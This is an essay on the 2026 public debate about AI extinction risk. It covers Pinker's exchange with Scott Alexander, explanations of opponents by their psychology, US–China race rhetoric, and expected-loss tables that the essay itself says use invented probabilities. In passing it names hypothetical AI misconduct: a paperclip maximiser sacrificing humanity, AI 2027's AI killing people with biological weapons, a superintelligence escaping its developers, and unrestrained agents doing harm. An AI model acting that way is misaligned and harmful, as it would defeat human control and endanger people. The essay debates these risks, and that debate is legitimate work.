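Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, and Pinker declined in an open letter. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises his reasons. He thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He objects that one of them, the "paperclip maximiser", in which an AI sacrifices humanity to make more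 paperclips, also assumes a system with a single obsessive goal.

Pinker admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful engineering with independent oversight, liability and human control. Independent oversight was also the first step in Amodei's plan, so Pinker and some of the people he criticises want similar things.

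Pinker claims that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that language models would improve much. He also notes that models that get better at translation tend to get better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without being trained specifically for those tasks, which suggests something like general ability.

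Alexander is more convincing than Pinker about Pinker's record, but that record concerns how capable AI will become, while Pinker's point about domination concerns the goals a capable system would have. The Hugging Face attack is a better reply to that point because it suggests that a system can do harm in pursuit of a mundane goal, even if it doesn't aim to rule anybody. Pinker can answer that he already worries about this kind of unrestrained agent.

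The two men were less careful about tone. Alexander called Pinker's public writing "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California forbids duels. He also imagined reading Pinker's words aloud on a stage and asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used that taunt as the first heading of his reply.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on 23 November, opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker cites Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three, then remarks that the forecasters' most likely year, 2027, is about six weeks away, though he mentions that their medians were later. But 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of very powerful AI, and the passage he quotes places the killing in mid-2030. A hurried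 reader could conclude that Alexander had predicted extinction within weeks.

Pinker has also argued that talk of doom makes people fatalistic. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed with the statement that the future looks grim, so people must look after themselves and those they love. The survey is weak support for his claim, because Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran it, also found that almost 80% of all respondents thought people must transform their way of life to create a better future. Many had evidently agreed with both statements, and expecting disaster had not made them give up.

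The table sorts these critics by what they doubt.

| Critic | Danger | Nearness | Value of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Engineers can keep AI controllable | Doubts it | Doubts it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Accept accidents and misuse, consider catastrophic misalignment speculative | Expect change over decades | Prefer stronger defences |
| Pinker | Accepts attacks and unrestrained agents, rejects doomsday | Treats these as current problems | Prefers oversight and liability |
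| Marcus | Finds it plausible | Doubts it | Supported a pause in 2023 |
| Sacks | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Says each company can slow down alone |

### Explaining opponents by their psychology

People on each side often explain what led their opponents into error before showing that they are wrong. C. S. Lewis mocked this habit in 1941 as "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy who learned that he need not refute an argument if he could explain how his opponent came to be so silly.

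Critics of AI warnings offer several explanations for them. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* suggests marketing and the "ego gratification" of holding humanity's fate in one's hands. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* blames a myth of super-smart men, which the industry cultivated and now seems to believe. Talking Points Memo compares researchers' estimates of extinction to late-night talk in a student dormitory, and links them to venture capital, where investors fund many improbable plans in case one succeeds.

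The people who warn about AI are no kinder to those they consider complacent. Yudkowsky said the conference panelists were acting calm for an audience that approved of sobriety. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes two commentators. Shakeel Hashim accused President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson of having "their heads in the sand", and Brian Beutler thought Trump wanted to prop up the economy in the short term. Financial interests can certainly bias people, and Huang sells chips while LeCun runs an AI company. It is harder to see what Narayanan and Kapoor, who are academics, would lose by being more frightened.

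Some of these explanations are probably true, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous. If vanity would lead researchers to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence of either danger or safety. The same is true of an executive's calm if his profits would keep him calm in either case. A listener who accepts both explanations should ignore the fear and the calm and examine the arguments.

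Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a historical version of the explanation. It lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier disasters that people expected to end civilisation, and looks for a social pattern behind these expectations. It finds no such popular fear during the Industrial Revolution, or from the 1860s, when trains and electric light changed city life. The nearest case was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. This history may show that modern societies are drawn to predictions of doom, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people started fearing technology could destroy civilisation after they had built weapons that could. The article concedes that readers must judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

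The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* has the same problem. It suggests that doomerism is a general condition of our time that attaches itself first to the climate and then to AI, and that people who have it never ask why it attracts them. It then argues that war between nuclear powers is what really deserves such fear. That may be right, but the diagnosis cannot show it, because anyone could say that fear of war is a symptom of the same condition.

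A psychological explanation is more useful when it makes testable predictions. Defector claims that alarmed insiders mostly want the public to accept AI as inevitable, not to slow it down. If so, they should avoid asking for a slowdown, yet nearly 1,400 AI company employees had asked for one in July. Yudkowsky's explanation implies that researchers will admit to more worry in private than in front of colleagues. The anonymous survey in which half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is consistent with this, although nobody recorded what the same people said in public.

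Talking Points Memo also reports a better criticism from Marcus, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields where they expect it to start. This criticism is about their competence, and a reader can check it by asking a biologist whether an AI-designed plague could kill everyone.

### The fear that someone else will win

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump spoke to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he conceded that "we can put guardrails", but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" who were raising things that would not happen. He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He denied minimising the risks and said that AI would do far more good than harm. The next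 day, in a live telephone call with Huang at a conference in Los Angeles, he called the idea that robots would take over the world "a hoax".

Trump also asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulation to protect an early lead. These accusations conflict, because the same rules cannot both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. If Trump is right that the rules would ruin them, Amodei was arguing against his own interest, which is a reason to think he was sincere.

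Speaker Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that the industry could regulate itself, and that hasty rules would lose the race to China, "a threat to every single American". Vice President JD Vance said that the companies already had the power to prevent bad outcomes: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." His advice is hard to reconcile with Johnson's warning. If the leading American labs followed it, the country would slow down unilaterally, which Trump and Johnson say would let China win.

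Other American politicians wanted to act. House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed compulsory "kill switches". Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Bernie Sanders planned to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone working on it.

China's government was as dismissive as Trump, but for a different reason. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Beijing also accused the slowdown's supporters of using a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to America and the world, so Guo may have been objecting to fear of China at least as much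 as to fear of AI.

Supporters of a slowdown thus face opposite accusations. The Global Times suspected a plan to contain China. In America, the author Robert Wright complained in May 2026 that a pro-AI lobby was smearing Sanders and two safety advocates as China's stooges, according to the links in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Either suspicion could be reasonable, depending on who slows down and whether America also withholds advanced chips.

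Developers who build something they consider dangerous also usually give fear of a rival as their reason. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the labs to a company selling a microwave oven that might destroy the human race. He can think of two reasons to make one: someone else will anyway, or it will make its owner immortal if it does not kill him. Coxon had heard the first reason at work, and complained that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped colleagues justify their speed.

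Fears about a rival's progress have sometimes been wrong and sometimes right. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they believed that Germany was building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to having one, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. The Soviet Union, however, did build a bomb, and tested it in 1949, several years before many American officials expected.

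Hashim calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from slowing down but each participant has a strong incentive to cheat. That is true if each side would most like to race while the other holds back, and then only enforcement can keep them to an agreement. But a government that expected uncontrolled AI to kill its own citizens would most like both sides to slow down, and would race only if it thought the other was racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and inspections that let each side see what the other is doing may be enough to solve it. John Strand, a security expert whom TechRadar interviewed, describes an assurance game when he says that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. Which game America and China are playing therefore depends partly on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. A president who believes the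 danger is a hoax has no reason to want either kind of agreement.

### One test for both fears

A person can fear both catastrophe and a Chinese victory. The same questions apply to each: how likely the loss is, how bad it would be, and how much the proposed action would change it.

Researchers have estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is, though their estimates vary enormously. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that some low estimates may already assume that governments will restrict AI, in which case they are no argument against restricting it. Trump and Johnson, by contrast, did not say in their reported remarks how likely China was to take the lead, or how long a slowdown would have to last before it did.

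They were also vague about what losing would mean, which could be anything from lost sales to a weaker army to permanent domination by an authoritarian state. Extinction is worse than any of these, and the danger does not depend on which country builds the system, because a superintelligence that escaped its Chinese developers would threaten China as well. People who appeal to competition assume that the winner will be able to control what it has built, and people who warn about AI reject that assumption.

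The effect of a slowdown depends on who joins it. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the last two columns show the sum of the two expected losses, counting a catastrophe as 100.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that China leads | Expected loss if a Chinese lead is 1/20 as bad as catastrophe | Expected loss if it is 1/5 as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 10% | 20% | 11 | 14 |
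| America slows down alone | 8% | 40% | 10 | 16 |
| Both slow down | 5% | 20% | 6 | 9 |

On these numbers, America should slow down alone only if a Chinese lead is less than a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. A joint slowdown is better than racing in both columns. China might cheat, and undetected cheating would leave America slowing down alone. Even if a Chinese lead is a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, an agreement to slow down would be better than racing unless the chance of such cheating was above about 70%.

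Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will reject the first column of this reasoning, and should say so instead of citing China. Someone who accepts the first column can still oppose a unilateral slowdown, but then has a strong reason to seek an agreement. Amodei, for his part, wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment, so he needs to show that they would make enough progress to justify the delay.

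The same test applies to the illnesses that AI might cure. About 60 million people die each year, so if faster development were certain to end all death, each year of delay would mean about 60 million deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than three-quarters of a point. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the yearly deaths, that threshold would fall to less than a tenth of a point.
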